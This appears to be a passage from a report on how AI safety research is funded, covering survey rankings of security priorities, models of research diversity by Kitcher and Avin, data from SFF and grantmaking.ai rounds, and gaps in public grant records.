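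A later survey supports part of this list. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted more than 20 people from industry, government and civil society for *AI Security Priorities*. Confidential computing ranked fourth in importance. It uses special hardware to protect a model's data and weights (the numbers it learned in training) while the model is running. A tamper-proof hardware module for storing weights ranked eighth. Participants considered a free online collection of security tools and guidance the best value for money.

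Four of the paper's authors work for or helped found companies that could gain customers if funders followed its advice, and the paper discloses this in detail. RAND, the research organisation where several other authors work, asked independent reviewers to look for any resulting bias. Confidential computing is among the more credible recommendations because respondents to a separate survey by O'Brien and colleagues had already rated it highly important.

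Neither survey measured how much money each topic already receives, so a high rating does not prove that a topic is neglected. Published calls and grants are a rough guide to existing funding. They include a $5 million fund that the company Mercor announced in September 2026, according to Manifund.

| Topic | Ratings by O'Brien and colleagues' experts | Who has asked for it or paid for it |
|---|---|---|
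| Monitoring and controlling AI agents | Importance 4.67, tractability 4.22 | Alignment Project, AI Forge, Mercor, AI Safety Fund, Coefficient |
| Tests for help with biological and similar weapons | Importance 4.67, tractability 4.33 | AI Safety Fund, in both rounds |
| Interactions among many agents | Consistently high | The 2026 multi-agent call, AI Safety Fund, Canada's part of the Alignment Project |
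| Confidential computing | Important, but not tractable with $10 million | Not named in any of these calls |

Monitoring and control look the most crowded, and confidential computing looks the most neglected. But a topic missing from every funding call may still have plenty of money. Coefficient includes security in its AI spending, and AI companies have strong reasons to protect their model weights.

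Neglected topics can also attract money quickly. In 2024 Oscar Delaney and two colleagues sorted 80 safety papers by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI by subject. They found few or none on multi-agent safety and expected the companies to have little reason to publish more. Two years later, Google DeepMind was helping to pay for a funding call on the subject worth up to $10 million. By then the AI Safety Fund had also made two grants for multi-agent safety, to Toronto and to the Institute for Decentralized AI. If funders all use the same list of neglected topics, they may all fund the top one at the same time.

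Funding for alignment research grew even faster. Transformer estimates that Open Philanthropy funded about $12 million of technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024. The Alignment Project alone put together three times that amount, and Resolution's grant is 13 times Open Philanthropy's total.

Some gaps are geographical. ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Safety Money Problem* reports that independent AI safety work in China has almost no money, although the country has 539 billionaires. Chinese law requires charities to register, accept government supervision and work under Communist Party leadership, which discourages the kind of independent foundation that funds much of the field elsewhere. Better coordination among Western funders would not remove this obstacle. SFF gave $719,000 to the Oxford China Policy Lab in 2025, but funding a lab in Oxford does not replace jobs in China. Astralis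 is one of the few funders that list China as a place where they want to build expertise.

### How sensible choices can narrow a field

Philip Kitcher, a philosopher of science, explained in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990) how a field can become too narrow even if everyone in it chooses sensibly. In his model, scientists choose between two methods for solving the same problem. Each additional person on a method raises its chance of success by less than the previous one did. At some point another scientist would be more useful on the less promising method, but a scientist who picks the method most likely to be right will never choose it.

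Suppose funders can pay for ten teams, and exactly one of two approaches to detecting deception can work. Approach A has a 70% chance of being the right one, and approach B has a 30% chance. Each team using the right approach has a 30% chance of success.

| How the teams choose | Teams on A | Teams on B | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All use the likelier approach | 10 | 0 | 68% |
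| Each maximises its own expected credit | 8 | 2 | 81% |
| A planner divides them as well as possible | 6 | 4 | 85% |

The teams in the second row want credit for the discovery and share it equally if several succeed. With eight teams on A, each of the two on B can expect 7.7% of the credit. If one of them moved to A, it could expect only 7.5%, so it stays. Kitcher's surprising result was that scientists who want credit can divide themselves among methods better than scientists who want only to back the right one.

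The same reasoning applies to funders. A foundation that wants to be known for a breakthrough has a reason to avoid a topic that ten others support. Foundations that care only about the best individual grant have no such reason, so ten of them can all choose approach A even if they keep their money separate and never speak to each other.

A common fund does not have to be narrow either. Its manager can reach the best division by considering all ten grants together. If the manager instead scores each proposal by its own chance of success and funds the top ten, every grant will go to approach A, as long as enough good teams propose it. The Alignment Project shows that one programme can aim for breadth. *The Alignment Project by UK AISI* says that the programme's call deliberately concentrated on areas that its organisers thought AI safety researchers underrated. Business Today's *OpenAI commits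 $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* reports that the resulting projects draw on fields as far apart as economics and cryptography.

Kitcher's planner knows how likely each approach is to work, which no real manager does. Shahar Avin's *Centralized Funding and Epistemic Exploration* (2019) drops this assumption. Avin simulated research as movement across a landscape, where each point is a possible project and its height is the project's value. Researchers with grants move uphill to better projects nearby. When a grant ends, its holder competes for a new one against newcomers, who start at random points. A discovery uses up the value of its own point, makes nearby projects less novel and can raise a new hill elsewhere.

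In one version of the simulation, a central funder picks the most valuable projects it can see, but it sees only those close to earlier research. In another, it picks projects at random. On large landscapes, methods that included random choice did significantly better than picking the best visible projects, because they led researchers to unexplored places. The advantage depended on the size of the landscape. Expert judgement is more useful when a field is small enough for a committee to see most of it.

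Parts of AI safety resemble each case. Reviewers know roughly what a good test of virus expertise looks like, so a committee can choose among proposals for one. But nobody knows which theory will make a much more capable system safe, so a committee choosing among theories is more likely to keep funding variations on familiar work. Avin's model leaves out projects that do harm. It also compares ways of choosing within a single funder, so it doesn't show whether five funders explore better than one.

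SFF's 2025 results offer some evidence on that question. Three groups of recommenders chose grants in the same round, and 33 of the 88 grants had support from only one group. Those 33 totaled $5.5 million, or 16% of the money, and included $754,000 for SecureBio. SFF also used a simulated recommender that averaged the value curves of all twelve human recommenders. It funded 28 of the 55 projects with support from at least two groups, but only three of the 33 with support from only one.

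Averaging opinions therefore seems to greatly narrow the range of projects funded. However, the simulated recommender had only a tenth of the money, and would have funded more projects on its list with a larger budget. A group may also have given a project nothing because another group had already funded it. The 33 grants were certainly unusual, but it is too early to know whether they were good choices.

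### Attempts to make searching cheaper

According to *We're building grantmaking.ai*, researchers fill in slightly different application forms for five funders, and outsiders can't tell whether a project is fully funded or will close without another $30,000.

A shared application form reduces the repetition and shows the same project to more people, but it doesn't give them more time to read. In the 2025 SFF round, thezvi spent well over the required hours as a recommender and still couldn't seriously investigate every promising application. If a shared form makes applying easier, funders will receive more applications and may rely even more on names they recognise.

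Public databases are meant to help funders see what others have already paid for. *Announcing Trace* introduced one that covers $2.8 billion of grants from more than 700 funders to over 1,800 recipients since 2003. Manifund built it, as at least the sixth database of its kind, because none of five similar ones was complete enough.

Manifund (2026) warns that AI assigned most of Trace's subject labels, that some labels may be wrong, and that some totals are guesses because the funders publish nothing. In August 2026 Trace's sources did not include the AI Safety Fund, and Trace had yet to add Lightcone Commons. A database like this also shows past grants better than pending ones, which funders need to know about to avoid accidental overlap.

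Checking for overlap is worthwhile mainly for large grants. Suppose a check takes an hour and costs $100. BlueDot's grants average about $7,200, so a check is worthwhile only if it prevents waste of more than about 1.4% of the grant's value. For the AI Safety Fund's 2025 grants, which averaged just over $450,000, the threshold is about 0.02%. Funders could reasonably ignore duplication among very small grants and call each other about large ones.

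In the summer of 2026, grantmaking.ai ran a $1 million round that tried to make information about applications available before funders made their decisions. *USD1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai* announced grants of $5,000 to $50,000 per project, with most of each application made public so that other donors could read it and fund the project themselves. Applicants had to update their pages if they found money elsewhere during the round. The organisers also set aside $100,000 for the writers of the best comments to give away, which gave outsiders an incentive to help find projects worth funding.

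| Stage | Applications |
|---|---|
| Received | 581 |
| Left after screening | 438 |
| Endorsed by a reviewer | 91 |
| Funded | 33 |

If every funded project had a reviewer's endorsement, 58 other endorsed projects went unfunded. Funding them all at the average grant of $30,303 would have cost another $1.76 million, less than 0.2% of what Coefficient expects to spend in 2026. They were therefore probably not left out because the field lacked money. Larger funders may not have known about them, may have thought them too small to investigate, or may have looked and disagreed with the reviewers.

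This is one of the few public lists of possibly missed projects in the field. It would be much more useful if somebody checked after a year which of the 58 had found other funding and what happened to the rest. Lightcone Commons imports applications from grantmaking.ai, so some of the projects may already be funded.

Openness also makes opinions less independent. The reviewers could see one another's scores, which may have made them agree more than they would have alone. They considered hiding the scores and may do so in future. One of the three reviewers, Marcus Abramovitch, also leads Manifund's Falcon Fund, so he will assess rejected applicants again if they apply there. Funders could keep the benefits of both openness and independent opinions by sharing applications immediately and scores only after every reviewer has written their own.

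### What the public record leaves out

Some grants are secret for good reasons. In their report on the Long-Term Future Fund, *April 2023*, Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023) counted 327 grants. Of these, 52 (16% of the grants and 12% of the money) had no public report because the grantees had asked for privacy. The fund's managers also referred two applications to other funders, and this kind of coordination barely appears in public data.

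Other gaps are larger and less justified. Coefficient committed $351 million to technical safety, security and training in 2025, but its public list for the main AI fund showed only $324 million. The total on its list for another fund, which covers catastrophic risks more broadly, fell by $12 million in two weeks in autumn 2026, apparently because Coefficient had changed the dates or categories of some grants. The OpenAI Foundation, which may be the second-largest funder, has published no list.

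The biggest omission is probably the safety work that AI companies do. They publish some of it, but they have good reasons to withhold security methods that an attacker could study. A foundation may therefore pay a university to rediscover something a company already knows. It may also avoid a subject because it assumes the companies have solved it, when they have barely started.

Nobody has compared the same field with and without coordination among funders. Lightcone Commons could do so if it reaches its goal of monthly rounds. In half the rounds, chosen at random, funders would see each other's plans from the start. In the other half, they would see them only after submitting their own first lists. Independent reviewers who did not know which rounds were which could then count the duplicated projects and the good ones that nobody funded.
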